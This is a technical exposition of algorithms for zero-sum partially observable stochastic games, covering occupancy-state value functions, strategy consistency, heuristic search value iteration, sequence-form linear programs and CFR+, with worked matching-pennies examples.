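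A player's own decision rules affect the marginal probabilities of their histories, but not the conditional probabilities of the other player's histories given their own. In the decentralised tiger example, player 2 listened at stage 0, while player 1 listened with probability 0.9 and otherwise opened the left door. Player 1's four histories therefore have marginal probabilities 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05. The conditional probability that player 2 heard "left" is 0.745 if player 1 listened and heard "left", and 0.5 if player 1 opened the door. If player 1 had listened with probability 0.6 instead, the marginal probabilities would be 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, but the conditional probabilities would be the same.

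For a fixed σ^{c,1}, V_t\* is concave in the marginal σ^{m,1}. Once player 2's strategy for the remaining stages is fixed, player 1 can find the best reply at each private history separately. If ν(θ^1) is the expected total from the best reply at θ^1, player 1's payoff is the sum of σ^{m,1}(θ^1) ν(θ^1) over all θ^1, which is linear in σ^{m,1}. Player 2 chooses the strategy that minimizes this sum, and a minimum of linear functions is concave.

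In matching pennies, the vector ν has one entry for player 1's history after heads and one for the history after tails. If player 2 always picks heads, ν is (2, −1), and if player 2 always picks tails, ν is (−1, 1). These two vectors give the two sides of the tent.

Concavity means that player 1 benefits from player 2's uncertainty. At p = 1/2, player 1's expected payoff is 0. If player 2 learned which side player 1 had picked, player 1 would get −1 whichever side it was.

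By the same argument with the players reversed, V_t\* is convex in player 2's marginal when player 2's conditional is fixed. Suppose both players hide a coin at stage 0 and guess the other's coin at stage 1, and the payoffs of the two lopsided games add up. If player 2 hides heads with probability u, the value at stage 1 is

min(3p − 1, 1 − 2p) + max(3u − 1, 1 − 2u).

This is a tent in p and a valley in u, so the whole surface is neither concave nor convex. (Buffet and colleagues describe the result by Wiggers and colleagues with "convex" and "concave" the other way round, but the tent shows that concavity belongs to the maximising player's marginal.)

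*HSVI for zs-POSGs Using Concavity, Convexity and Lipschitz Properties* (Delage, Buffet and Dibangoye, 2022) uses this to describe a single backward step. When player 1 changes the rule for stage t, only player 1's marginal at stage t + 1 changes, and it changes linearly. The expression in square brackets in the Bellman equation is therefore concave in β^1_t and, by symmetry, convex in β^2_t. The one-stage problem may be "abnormal", but a search for player 1's best rule cannot get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global.

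### How fast the value can change

A small change in the occupancy state can only cause a small change in the value. Delage and colleagues prove that, with γ = 1,

|V_t\*(σ) − V_t\*(σ′)| ≤ λ_t ‖σ − σ′‖_1, where λ_t = ½(H − t)(r_max − r_min).

Here ‖σ − σ′‖_1 is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. A function that satisfies such a bound is *Lipschitz continuous*. With γ < 1, (1 − γ^{H−t})/(1 − γ) replaces H − t.

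The constant comes from a worst case. Over the remaining H − t stages, the expected totals after two joint histories can differ by at most (H − t)(r_max − r_min). Moving probability d from one history to the other therefore changes the value of a fixed strategy profile by at most d times this amount. The move changes two probabilities by d each, so the sum of absolute differences changes by 2d, hence the factor of ½ in the constant. The same bound holds after we take the minimum and maximum over strategies.

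In matching pennies, rewards range from −1 to 2 and one stage remains, so λ_1 = 1.5. Changing p by d changes the sum of absolute differences by 2d, so the value changes by at most 3d. The left side of the tent has a slope of 3, so no smaller constant would work.

A planner needs both properties to reuse what it has learned. Suppose it has found a vector ν for some strategy of player 2 and the conditional σ̃^{c,1}. At any other occupancy state σ,

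V_t\*(σ) ≤ Σ_{θ^1} σ^{m,1}(θ^1) ν(θ^1) + λ_t ‖σ − σ^{m,1} σ̃^{c,1}‖_1.

If σ has the same conditional, the last term is zero and the vector alone gives an upper bound. If player 2 used different rules earlier, the conditional is usually different, and the last term accounts for the difference. Concavity alone would be of little use, because the search keeps reaching new conditionals. Continuity also lets the search terminate even though there are infinitely many occupancy states.

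### Optimal pieces that don't fit together

The Bellman equation gives the value of matching pennies, but the rules it produces for player 2 may be useless. Player 2 is indifferent at p = 0.4, so every probability q of heads is optimal in the subgame. In the whole game, player 1 can change p and earn the larger of 3q − 1 and 1 − 2q:

| Player 2's probability of heads, q | Player 1's payoff at p = 0.4 | Player 1's payoff after a best response |
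|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 2 |

Only q = 0.4 is safe. Delage and colleagues call a rule *locally consistent* if it is optimal in its subgame and *globally consistent* if it is also part of an equilibrium of the whole game. "Always heads" is locally consistent but not globally consistent.

The problem also arises when player 2 is not exactly indifferent. If the planner misjudges p slightly and solves the subgame at p = 0.39, the only optimal rule is "always heads", while at p = 0.41 it is "always tails", and neither rule is safe.

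Player 1's rule for stage 0 doesn't have this problem, because player 1 chooses p to maximise the payoff after player 2's best reply. Later rules can have it, because the planner calculates them for an occupancy state based on assumed earlier rules for the opponent. In a longer game, this can affect both players.

The safe strategy is still among the locally consistent ones. Buffet and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of the whole game is also an equilibrium of every subgame it reaches, since otherwise a player could improve by changing only their later rules. But working backwards needs extra information to select the safe strategy from the others. In matching pennies, that information is player 1's payoff from a rule after heads and after tails separately, rather than the average payoff at p = 0.4. There are three main ways to supply it.

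### Storing strategies with their value vectors

Delage and colleagues store each of player 2's strategies with its vector ν and choose the final strategy by mixing the stored ones. In matching pennies, for example, this corrects a bad choice.

Suppose the planner first solves the subgame at p = 0.4 and happens to record "always heads" with the vector (2, −1). If this were player 2's only strategy, player 1's best choice would be p = 1, which would earn 2. The planner therefore looks at p = 1 next, finds that player 2's best rule there is "always tails", and stores it with the vector (−1, 1).

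At stage 0, the planner lets player 2 follow "always heads" with probability ψ and "always tails" otherwise. Player 1 then gets 2ψ − (1 − ψ) = 3ψ − 1 from heads and −ψ + (1 − ψ) = 1 − 2ψ from tails. The larger of these payoffs is smallest at ψ = 0.4, where both equal 0.2. This mixture is player 2's equilibrium strategy, although neither stored rule was safe on its own. Storing "always heads" did no harm because its vector records that player 1 can earn 2 against it.

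In longer games, each stored item contains a decision rule for one stage and a probability distribution over items for the next. A player can use these items directly by drawing one, applying its rule, drawing the next item from its distribution, and repeating this at each stage. The planner can also convert the items into an ordinary behavioural strategy. If the planner's upper and lower bounds on the value of the game are within ε of each other, so are the security levels of the strategies it extracts for the two players.

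The disadvantage of this method is the extra bookkeeping. A planner usually deletes a vector once others give better bounds everywhere, but here it has to keep the vector's strategy because Delage and colleagues build later strategies out of earlier ones.

### Planning with sets of occupancy states

Escudie and colleagues have each player plan from an occupancy set, which depends only on that player's own past rules. When the player adds a rule, the next set contains every occupancy state that could result from any rule the opponent might use.

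In matching pennies, player 2 can't affect p, so player 2's set at stage 1 is the whole interval from 0 to 1. Player 2 has to choose a single q for the whole set and judges each q by its worst p. Player 1's payoff is linear in p, so the worst p is always either 1, where player 1 gets 3q − 1, or 0, where player 1 gets 1 − 2q. Player 2 does best with q = 0.4. "Always heads" (q = 1) now concedes 2.

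For a game with several stages, Escudie and colleagues count all the rewards at the end. An occupancy state after the last stage is enough to calculate the expected total reward of the profile that led to it. The value of a final set for player 1 is the lowest expected total among its occupancy states. At each earlier stage, player 1 picks the rule that leads to the set with the highest value. The opponent makes no separate choice in this recursion, because the set already includes everything the opponent might have done.

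These sets are usually infinite, so comparing them directly is difficult. Fortunately, their values follow from those of individual occupancy states. If g(σ) is the expected discounted reward before stage t, the value of player 1's set at stage t is the minimum of

g(σ) + γ^t V_t\*(σ)

over all σ in the set. For player 2, it is the maximum. The planner can therefore use the ordinary Bellman equation to calculate values.

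The planner can't find the rule itself by looking only at the worst occupancy state, though. In matching pennies, the worst state for player 2 is p = 0.4, at the peak of the tent, and every q is optimal there, so the planner has to compare rules over the whole set. A 2026 version of the method by Escudie and colleagues computes values faster but still extracts the strategies from occupancy sets.

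### Re-solving a subgame during play

Programs for large games often can't store a detailed strategy for every situation, so they can discard the strategy for a subgame and calculate a new one if play reaches it. Re-solving the subgame only for the expected occupancy state would bring back the problem with "always heads". In 2014, Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Michael Bowling showed how to avoid this by adding constraints.

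Suppose player 2 wants to re-solve stage 1 of matching pennies. For each of player 1's private histories, player 2 has kept one number: the most that player 1 could get there against the original strategy. Under q = 0.4 this is 0.2 after heads and 0.2 after tails. The new strategy must not give player 1 more than the stored amount at either history, so it must satisfy

3q − 1 ≤ 0.2 and 1 − 2q ≤ 0.2.

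The only solution is q = 0.4. If the stored amounts were 0.3 instead, player 2 could choose any q from 0.35 to about 0.43 and would concede at most 0.1 more than the value of the game.

Burch and colleagues enforce the constraints by giving the opponent, player 1, an extra choice at the start of the subgame. At each private history, player 1 can take the stored amount and stop, or play on. Chance draws the joint history in proportion to the product of its own factor and player 2's realisation weight, leaving out player 1's weight, so the calculation does not rely on a guess about how player 1 has played.

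In matching pennies, player 1 is then equally likely to have either of the two histories. Against "always heads", player 1 would continue after heads and get 2, or stop after tails and get 0.2, for an average of 1.1. Player 2 therefore chooses q = 0.4, which reduces player 1's average to 0.2.

Re-solving needs just one stored number for each of the opponent's private histories, but those numbers have to come from a strategy calculated earlier. If that strategy was poor, the constraints only guarantee that the new one is no more exploitable than the old one. The method also needs computing time during the game, whereas the other two do their calculations in advance.

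### Did the earlier reductions get the game wrong?

Escudie and colleagues call a translation from one game to another *lossless* if every strategy profile has the same value in both games, equilibria in one correspond to equilibria in the other, and no player gains or loses information. In 2025 they claimed the first lossless reduction of a general zero-sum POSG to a stochastic game, a game whose state the players can see. They said that earlier occupancy Markov games failed the equilibrium condition because neither player can see the occupancy state.

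Whether this is right depends on the earlier paper. It applies to Wiggers and colleagues, who treated past decision rules as public, and to the 2020 paper by Buffet and colleagues, in which both players of the translated game know the next occupancy state. For actual play, Buffet and colleagues advise player 2 to pick the rule that minimises the upper bound at the current occupancy state. At p = 0.4, that rule could be "always heads".

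The Bellman equation itself is not in doubt, because Delage and colleagues later proved it without assuming that past rules are public.

The players in the translated game of Delage, Buffet and Dibangoye also know the occupancy state, so the same objection applies. But the paper builds its final strategies from stored mixtures, which are safe for the reason given above, rather than from the separate subgame solutions.

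In *HSVI Can Solve Zero-Sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Delage and colleagues keep ordinary behavioural strategies, which preserves the values and the equilibria, so the objection doesn't apply to their game.

Experiments also suggest that these strategies are sound. In tests published by Escudie and colleagues in 2026, Delage and colleagues' method solved the three-stage competitive tiger problem with an exploitability of 0.00, compared with 0.02 for both of Escudie and colleagues' own methods. But it took 291 seconds, while theirs took less than 50, and it ran out of time with four stages.

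The 2025 reduction describes the problem as a stochastic game in which each player knows their own state. Its advantage is that researchers can adapt existing methods for such games instead of designing special bookkeeping for each algorithm.

The new game's equilibria don't match the original game's one to one, although the introduction to the 2025 paper requires them to. Two strategies can prescribe different rules for occupancy sets they never reach and still lead to identical play. The definition in the 2026 paper allows several equilibria of the new game to correspond to the same equilibrium of the original.

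### When one player commits first

In a leader-follower game, the leader commits to a strategy and the follower sees it before choosing a reply. This doesn't change the value of a zero-sum game, but it removes player 2's problem in matching pennies. "Always heads" is a good reply to a leader who has committed to p = 0.4, because the leader can't then switch to heads.

If the payoffs are not exactly opposed, working backwards in this way can give the wrong answer for the leader. Suppose a new shop decides whether to open next to an established one, which can respond with a price war. The established shop earns 3 if the newcomer stays away, 1 if the newcomer opens and there is no price war, and 0 if there is one. The newcomer earns 0, 1 and −1 in these three cases. Once the newcomer has opened, the established shop prefers to avoid a price war, so working backwards gives the result that the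 newcomer opens and the established shop earns 1. If the established shop instead commits in advance to answering with a price war, the newcomer stays away and the established shop earns 3.

The leader's best commitment includes an action that is not optimal in its own subgame, because the threat of that action changes what the follower does earlier. A planner for such games therefore has to track how the leader's later rules affect the follower's earlier choices, as well as the leader's best value for each subgame.

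## Search over partial strategy profiles and infinite branching

The Bellman equation gives the value of any occupancy state, but a planner can't list these values stage by stage because there are infinitely many occupancy states. Many of them arise only if somebody plays badly. A planner can avoid most of these by searching forwards from the first stage, but if the players randomise, this search has infinitely many branches at every step.

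### The search tree

The root of the search tree is the empty profile. A node at depth t is a partial strategy profile β_{0:t−1}, or its occupancy state σ_t. Each edge from this node adds one decision rule per player for stage t and leads to the node β_{0:t}, whose occupancy state is T(σ_t, β_t). The nodes at depth H are complete strategy profiles.

Each edge of the search tree is a pair of decision rules that cover every private history at that stage, whereas an edge of the game tree is a single action or a random draw. The search tree has no chance moves, because an occupancy state already contains every possible outcome with its probability.

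In two-stage matching pennies, the root has one child for each probability p that player 1 can assign to heads, if we merge histories that differ only in player 2's irrelevant first action. Each of these nodes has one child for each probability q that player 2 can assign to heads.

### Continuous states and continuous choices

Delage, Buffet and Dibangoye attribute the infinite branching of this tree to its continuous occupancy states and continuous decision rules. The decision rules would cause infinite branching even without the continuous states, which are not enough to cause it by themselves.

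In a POMDP, a single player's beliefs form a continuum, but each belief has only finitely many successors, at most one for each combination of an action and an observation. In the single-player tiger problem, there are three actions and two noises, so a belief has at most six successors. A search from one starting belief can therefore examine every possible course of play within a fixed number of stages. Hansen (1998), in *Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space*, cites a 1973 result that such a search finds a nearly optimal plan in finite time if future rewards are discounted.

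A team that uses deterministic rules also has finitely many choices at each stage, though the number grows quickly from one stage to the next. With two actions and two observations, each player has 2^(2^t) rules for stage t, and a node has a child for every pair of rules.

In a zero-sum game, the same players choose probabilities. Even at stage 0, each player can pick any number between 0 and 1, so the root has uncountably many children.

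| Problem with two actions and two observations per player | What an edge adds | Children of one node |
|---|---|---|
| One player | An action and an observation | At most 4 |
| Team with deterministic rules | One deterministic rule per player | 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and about 4.3 billion at stages 0 to 4 |
| Zero-sum game with randomised rules | One randomised rule per player | Uncountably many |

One-sided games, in which player 2 sees everything, have infinite branching too, because player 1's next belief depends on player 2's probabilities. In the example of the network under attack, the defender's next belief that the network is compromised can be any number from 0 to 0.2.

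### Multi-agent A\*

When the number of children is finite, a planner can use a good bound to avoid examining most of them. *MAA\** (Szer, Charpillet and Zilberstein, 2005) does this for teams with multi-agent A\*, which adapts the standard shortest-path algorithm A\*. A\* always continues from the most promising partial solution.

For each partial profile, the algorithm adds the expected reward from the stages already planned to an overestimate of the reward the team can get in the remaining stages. The sum is an upper bound on the value of every complete profile that begins this way. The algorithm repeatedly takes the open node with the highest bound and adds its children to the list of open nodes. Once it has a complete profile, it discards every node whose bound is no higher than that profile's value. When no open nodes remain, the best complete profile found is optimal.

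To get the overestimate, Szer and colleagues pretend that the hidden state is revealed after the planned stages and that a single controller chooses both players' actions from then on. If h(s) is the most this controller can earn from state s, the overestimate is

Σ_s Pr(s | β_{0:t−1}) h(s).

The estimate can't be too low, because after any joint history, no real continuation earns more than the average of h(s) under the belief at that history, and averaging over the joint histories gives the formula. It also takes little computation, because the planner needs only one value for each combination of state and number of remaining stages, and can reuse these values at every node of the same depth.

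For the two rescuers, who have received their signals but not yet chosen a door, this bound is 10, because a controller who knew where the victim was would always send both to the right door. Oliehoek and colleagues also describe a tighter bound, in which the players share their observations but don't learn the state. It is 6 here. The true optimum falls from 5.36 to 0 when the penalty for splitting up rises from 2 to 20, but neither bound depends on this penalty, because a single controller would never split the rescuers up.

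Szer and colleagues tested the algorithm on a problem in which two senders share a network channel and their messages collide if both transmit at once. Each sender has two actions and two observations, so there are about 1.07 billion pairs of deterministic strategies for four stages. The algorithm evaluated 33,556,500 complete or partial pairs, about 3% of that number. This total equals

4 + 16 + 8 × 256 + 512 × 65,536,

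which is what we would get if the search expanded the root, one node at depth 1, eight at depth 2 and 512 at depth 3. Almost all of the work was therefore at the last stage. In the four-stage decentralised tiger problem, the saving was much larger. The algorithm evaluated about 945 million pairs, compared with 2 × 10^14 possible complete pairs.

Expanding even one node at the last stage can take a lot of computation. With two actions and two observations, each last-stage node in a four-stage problem has 65,536 children, while a brute-force search of the entire three-stage problem evaluates only 128², or 16,384, policy pairs. Oliehoek and colleagues report that this led Sven Seuken and Shlomo Zilberstein to conclude in 2008 that multi-agent A\* could handle at most one more stage than brute force.

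Part of the remedy is to avoid creating all the children. Szer and colleagues create them one at a time and stop when a complete profile is worth as much as its parent's upper bound, since no sibling can be worth more. Oliehoek and colleagues create a child only when it is a candidate for further expansion, and they also merge equivalent histories. They solved problems with much longer horizons than Seuken and Zilberstein had thought possible.

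This remedy doesn't work unchanged with a continuum of children, because every probability p has others arbitrarily close to it, so there may be no next-best child. A zero-sum game also needs more than one bound, because a child that is better for one player is worse for the other, whereas a team's planner can choose the child that is best for both players.

### Why a grid is not enough

The obvious way to make the number of branches finite is to allow only certain probabilities. In the lopsided matching pennies game with γ = 1, player 1 is guaranteed the smaller of 3p − 1 and 1 − 2p. With deterministic rules or a grid in quarters, the choices are:

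| Player 1's probability of heads, p | Guaranteed payoff | Allowed with deterministic rules | Allowed with a grid in quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | No | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | No | No |
| 0.5 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | No | Yes |
| 1 | −1 | Yes | Yes |

Deterministic rules guarantee player 1 only −1, and the grid guarantees 0, while the value of the game is 0.2. If player 2 also has to use quarters, player 2 can hold player 1 to 0.5 at best. The grid therefore shows only that the value is between 0 and 0.5.

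A finer grid doesn't always help. A grid in sixteenths guarantees player 1 a payoff of 0.125, the same as a grid in eighths. A grid in tenths happens to include the right probability, 0.4, but that probability depends on the payoffs. If the payoff for two heads were 4 instead of 2, for example, it would be 2/7, which is not on the grid. Even a grid in tenths is far too large to search at stage 3.

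Sampling the branches has a similar weakness. In 2015, Auke Wiggers proposed running a separate search for each player's strategy and using the difference between the guarantees they found to measure the remaining error. Delage and colleagues tested two versions, which produced reasonable strategies quickly but then struggled to improve them. After an hour on the four-stage competitive tiger problem, the gaps between the players' guarantees in the two versions were still 12.1% and 7.7% of the largest possible gap.

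### Ruling out choices that the search never visits

A planner can do better by using the value at one point to rule out other points nearby. In matching pennies, the value is Lipschitz in p, so changing p by d changes the value by at most 3d. Each value the planner calculates therefore bounds the values around it.

Suppose the planner first tries p = 0 and p = 1, which are both worth −1. The value at any other p can't exceed either −1 + 3p or −1 + 3(1 − p). The smaller of these limits is highest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.5. The planner tries p = 0.5 next, which is worth 0. The highest limit is now 0.25, at p ≈ 0.417 and p ≈ 0.583. The planner tries p ≈ 0.417, which is worth about 0.167.

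Four evaluations show that the value of the game lies between 0.167 and 0.25. They also bound the value at every p, although the planner has tried only four. If it continued, it would mostly try points close to 0.4, because the upper bounds elsewhere would soon be too low to justify more evaluations there.

Buffet and colleagues build the upper and lower bounds of their 2020 algorithm from limits of this kind, with one cone around each occupancy state the search has visited. Delage and colleagues combine these limits with the value vectors from the backward calculation, which usually give much tighter bounds. Both groups use their bounds in a version of heuristic search value iteration (HSVI).

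### HSVI for one player

In *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs*, Smith and Simmons (2004) developed the method for a single player. It keeps an upper bound U and a lower bound L on the value of every belief, and simulates one possible course of events at a time from the initial belief.

At each belief, the search takes the action with the highest upper bound. If that bound is too high, exploring the action will eventually lower it, and the search will switch to another action. If the search chose actions by their lower bounds instead, it might never examine a better action whose lower bound was still low.

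The search then has to choose which observation to follow. Suppose the gap U − L at the start must be at most ε. A belief at stage t passes if its gap is at most ε/γ^t. This limit is looser at later stages because, after an update, the gap at a belief is at most γ times the average gap at its successors. The search follows the observation that contributes most to the gap, measured by its probability times the amount by which the gap at the next belief exceeds that belief's limit. When it reaches a belief that passes, it turns back and updates the bounds on the way.

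*Point-Based POMDP Algorithms* (2005) explains that a belief passes after an update if all its successors pass. The chosen action leads to finitely many successors, so the search can handle them one at a time.

### HSVI for two opponents

The version for zero-sum games needs initial bounds for every occupancy state. To get an upper bound, the planner can make the problem easier for player 1. Delage, Buffet and Dibangoye let player 2 act at random and calculate player 1's best response. Buffet and colleagues also suggest letting player 1 see the hidden state or turning player 2 into a teammate. Making the observations public doesn't guarantee an upper bound, because player 2 might benefit more than player 1. The planner finds the lower bound in the same way with the players reversed.

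The search then repeats the following steps, starting from the root each time:

1. Compare the gap U_t(σ_t) − L_t(σ_t) with a threshold for stage t. If the gap is no larger than the threshold, turn back.
2. Choose a rule for player 1 as if the upper bound were the true value of the later stages, and a rule for player 2 as if the lower bound were. Both choices are optimistic, since player 1 wants a high value and player 2 a low one. A linear program finds each rule without listing the alternatives.
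3. Move to the next occupancy state, T(σ_t, β_t), and return to step 1. At the last stage, solve the one-stage game exactly instead.
4. On the way back, update both bounds at each occupancy state along the path, and store the strategies on which they rest.

The search ends when the gap at the root is at most ε. Each pair of rules leads to a single occupancy state, so the search doesn't have to choose an observation to follow.

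The optimistic rules are only for exploring. In the real game, player 1's strategy comes from the lower bound, because player 1 can guarantee it, and player 2's strategy comes from the upper bound.

In matching pennies, the initial upper bound assumes that player 2 picks heads half the time. Player 1 then expects 0.5 from heads and 0 from tails, so the upper bound at stage 1 is 0.5p and the upper bound at the root is 0.5. The lower bound at the root is 0, which player 1 can guarantee by picking heads half the time.

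| Descent | Player 1's optimistic choice of p | Value found at that p | Upper bound at the root afterwards | Lower bound at the root afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | – | – | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

On the first descent, player 1 picks p = 1, where the upper bound 0.5p is highest. The planner finds that player 2 should reply with tails, which gives a second upper bound of 1 − 2p. The search next tries p = 0.4, where the two bounds cross and the smaller of them is highest. The value there equals the upper bound, so the search ends, having found the equilibrium probability without reducing the infinitely many choices of p to a grid.

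### Thresholds that cover a whole ball

In longer games, the search may not reach a crossing point so quickly. Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2017), point out a difficulty that doesn't arise with one player. After the search has reduced the gap at one belief, the opponent can change their probabilities slightly and lead the search to another belief, arbitrarily close to the first, where the gap is still too large. This could keep happening, so the search might never end.

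Their solution is to demand more accuracy at the points that the search visits, so that all the points nearby also pass. Delage and colleagues use the same idea for occupancy states. Suppose an update reduces the gap at σ to at most γ·thr(t + 1), where thr(t) is the threshold for stage t. Now take any other occupancy state σ′ in the ball of radius ρ around σ, meaning that ‖σ − σ′‖_1 ≤ ρ. The upper bound at σ′ is at most λ_t ρ higher than at σ, and the lower bound is at most λ_t ρ lower. The gap at σ′ is therefore at most

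γ·thr(t + 1) + 2λ_t ρ.

If this equals thr(t), the whole ball passes. The thresholds therefore start at thr(0) = ε and follow the rule

thr(t + 1) = (thr(t) − 2λ_t ρ)/γ.

For example, a game with three stages, no discounting, and rewards that range from −1 to 1 has r_max − r_min = 2 and Lipschitz constants λ_0 = 3, λ_1 = 2 and λ_2 = 1. The thresholds are ε at stage 0, ε − 6ρ at stage 1 and ε − 6ρ − 4ρ = ε − 10ρ at stage 2. All three must be positive, so for ε = 0.1 the radius ρ must be below 0.01.

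| Radius ρ | Threshold at stage 0 | Threshold at stage 1 | Threshold at stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.094 | 0.09 |
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 0.009 | 0.1 | 0.046 | 0.01 |

Solving the last stage exactly reduces the gap at the visited point to zero, so the gap within a ball of radius ρ is at most 2ρ. The whole ball passes if 2ρ ≤ ε − 10ρ, which here means ρ is at most about 0.0083. If ρ is between about 0.0083 and 0.01, only a smaller ball passes at the last stage, but the search still ends. Delage and colleagues require ρ to be below about 0.0042 in this example, because they include the extra margin and use Lipschitz constants twice as large.

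With a larger radius, the search needs fewer balls, but the thresholds are tighter, so it has to reach a smaller gap in each ball and its descents are longer. Delage and colleagues set the radius to the middle of the permitted range in their experiments.

### Why the search ends

Suppose the search never ended. Since each descent has at most H stages, the search would have to expand infinitely many nodes at some stage. Let t be the latest such stage. From some point on, the search expands no nodes at stages later than t, so every node it reaches at stage t + 1 already passes.

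The occupancy states and decision rules for stage t lie in a bounded space with finitely many dimensions, so infinitely many of them can't all stay a minimum distance apart. If the search expanded infinitely many nodes at stage t, it would eventually return to almost the same occupancy state and choose almost the same rules as before. The bounds it stored on the earlier visit would already be accurate for this combination, so the next update would make the occupancy state and a ball around it pass the stopping test. Any later descent that entered the ball would turn back. Only finitely many such balls are needed, so the search can expand only finitely many nodes at stage t.

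The rules have to be close as well as the occupancy states. The proof by Delage and colleagues starts with pairs of occupancy states and rules but then treats a node as settled once the search has settled one of its children. The first descent in matching pennies shows that this isn't enough, because it leaves no gap at p = 1 but a gap of 0.2 at the root. Taking the rules into account repairs the proof but increases the number of balls. The proof by Horák and colleagues for one-sided games doesn't have this problem, because player 1's next belief can take only finitely many values for a given strategy of player 2, and the proof requires all of them to pass.

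With discounting, the search ends even if the game has no last stage, because the thresholds grow until they exceed any possible gap. For γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and rewards from −1 to 1, the radius must be below 0.0005. With a radius of 0.00025, every descent ends by stage 57. Cutting the game off required 51 stages for the same error, but that calculation did not allow for the error within the balls.

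### What the guarantee is worth

When it ends, the search gives the value of the game to within ε, and neither player's strategy has an exploitability above ε. If the planner stops the search early, the bounds are still valid but further apart. Delage and colleagues found that the strategies were often better than these bounds guaranteed.

The proof says little about how long the search takes. It limits the number of descents only by the number of balls needed to cover the space at each stage, and this number is enormous. If a distribution has d free numbers, one ball of radius ρ covers at most a fraction

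C(2d, d) · (ρ/2)^d

of the space of all distributions, where C(2d, d) is the number of ways to choose d things from 2d. With one free number, as in matching pennies, this fraction is ρ, so 200 balls of radius 0.005 are enough. With two actions and two observations per player, a distribution over the joint histories at stage 2 has 255 free numbers, and covering the space takes more than 10^511 balls.

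Most of these distributions can't occur, because the partial profile has only 10 free probabilities at that stage. But if each of the 10 needed 200 intervals, there would still be about 10^23 combinations. At stage 3, with 42 free probabilities, there would be about 4 × 10^96.

The search usually needs far fewer descents than this, because it concentrates on occupancy states that look good to both players. It can also take longer on a smaller game. Horák and colleagues tested it on one-sided games in which defenders guard checkpoints against an intruder. It solved a game with 4,656 states in under 27 minutes, but took three and a half hours on one with 964. The smaller game had one defender instead of two at the first checkpoint, which made it harder to coordinate the defence.

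## Computing without listing the decision rules

At every occupancy state it visits, a search such as HSVI has to choose a decision rule for each player from a continuum. But with two actions and two observations, a rule for stage 3 consists of only 64 free probabilities, and several methods can solve for those without listing the rules. How long a game these methods can handle depends mostly on what they have to keep in memory.

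### One linear program for the whole game

The sequence-form program represents player 1's strategy by its realisation weights, with one variable ρ^1(θ^1, a^1) for each private history and action. A second set of variables, w(θ^2), represents player 2's best response. For each private history θ^2 of player 2, w(θ^2) is player 1's expected total from there on, weighted by the probability that chance and player 1 allow play to reach θ^2.

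The program maximises w at player 2's empty history. The weights must satisfy the usual linear conditions, and for every history θ^2 and action a^2,

w(θ^2) ≤ Σ_{θ^1, a^1} ρ^1(θ^1, a^1) C(θ) γ^t r(θ, a) + Σ_{z^2} w(θ^2, a^2, z^2).

Here θ = (θ^1, θ^2), a = (a^1, a^2), and C(θ) is the chance factor. The last sum drops out at the last stage. Because the inequality must hold for every a^2, w(θ^2) can't exceed the total after player 2's best action. The program therefore optimises player 1's strategy and calculates player 2's best response at the same time.

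In the lopsided matching pennies game with γ = 1, the program is to maximise w subject to

w ≤ 3p − 1 and w ≤ 1 − 2p.

The solution is p = 0.4 and w = 0.2. Every linear program has a dual. Here the dual gives the two inequalities weights of 0.4 and 0.6, which are player 2's equilibrium probabilities, so solving one program gives exact strategies for both players.

The number of variables grows exponentially with the horizon, and the number of coefficients grows faster because the program includes a reward for each joint history and pair of actions. In the decentralised tiger problem, where each player has three actions and two observations, a five-stage game has 4,666 weights per player and up to 15.5 million reward coefficients. A seven-stage game has 167,962 weights per player and up to 20 billion coefficients, which is too many for an ordinary computer's memory.

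### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) starts with any pair of strategies and improves them over many iterations, adjusting the probabilities at each private history separately.

At a history θ, the *regret* for an action a is how much more the player would have earned by taking a there than by following the current probabilities. CFR weights this difference by the probability that the moves of chance and the opponent lead to θ. It leaves out the player's own probability of getting there, because otherwise the player would never improve at a history that their current strategy avoids.

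The program adds up the regrets over all iterations. If R(θ, a) is the running total, the next probability of a is

β(a | θ) = max(R(θ, a), 0) / Σ_{a′} max(R(θ, a′), 0),

and all actions are equally likely if no total is positive. CFR+, which Oskari Tammelin published in 2014, also resets negative totals to zero after each iteration. An action that did badly at first can then come back as soon as it starts to do well.

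Suppose both players in lopsided matching pennies start with fair coins and update at the same time. Heads earns player 1 an expected 0.5 and tails earns 0, for an average of 0.25. The regrets are 0.25 for heads and −0.25 for tails. The negative regret resets to zero, so player 1 next picks heads with certainty. Player 2 has meanwhile switched to tails, so player 1 gets −1. Tails would have earned 1, which adds 2 to the total regret for tails. Player 1's next probability of heads is 0.25/2.25, or about 0.11, and the one after that is 0. The strategies keep swinging, but their average approaches the equilibrium.

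CFR+ needs only two numbers for each private history and action, one for the regret and one for the average strategy. However, each iteration has to account for all the joint histories, and a simple implementation keeps the whole game tree in memory.

In October 2026, Escudie and colleagues reduced this burden by running CFR+ on groups of probabilistically equivalent histories. But this equivalence depends on the players' earlier decision rules, which CFR+ changes at every iteration. The paper doesn't explain how the program carries regrets over when the groups change.

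### Choosing a rule against stored replies

HSVI solves a smaller linear program at each occupancy state it visits. Suppose the planner has stored several replies for player 2, each consisting of a rule for the current stage and a value vector for the next. Delage and colleagues show that the upper bound from each reply k is linear in player 1's rule, so the planner can maximise v subject to

v ≤ Σ_{θ^1, a^1} β^1(a^1 | θ^1) M_k(θ^1, a^1)

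for every stored reply k. The number M_k(θ^1, a^1) combines the immediate reward, the later value and the correction for a reply that the planner calculated at a different occupancy state. In matching pennies, with "always heads" and "always tails" in store, this gives the same two inequalities as the sequence form.

At stage 3 with two actions and two observations, the program has 128 probabilities, the variable v and one inequality per stored reply. The planner must store every reply the search adds. Each value vector has one entry for every private history at the next stage, so the vectors get longer as the horizon grows.

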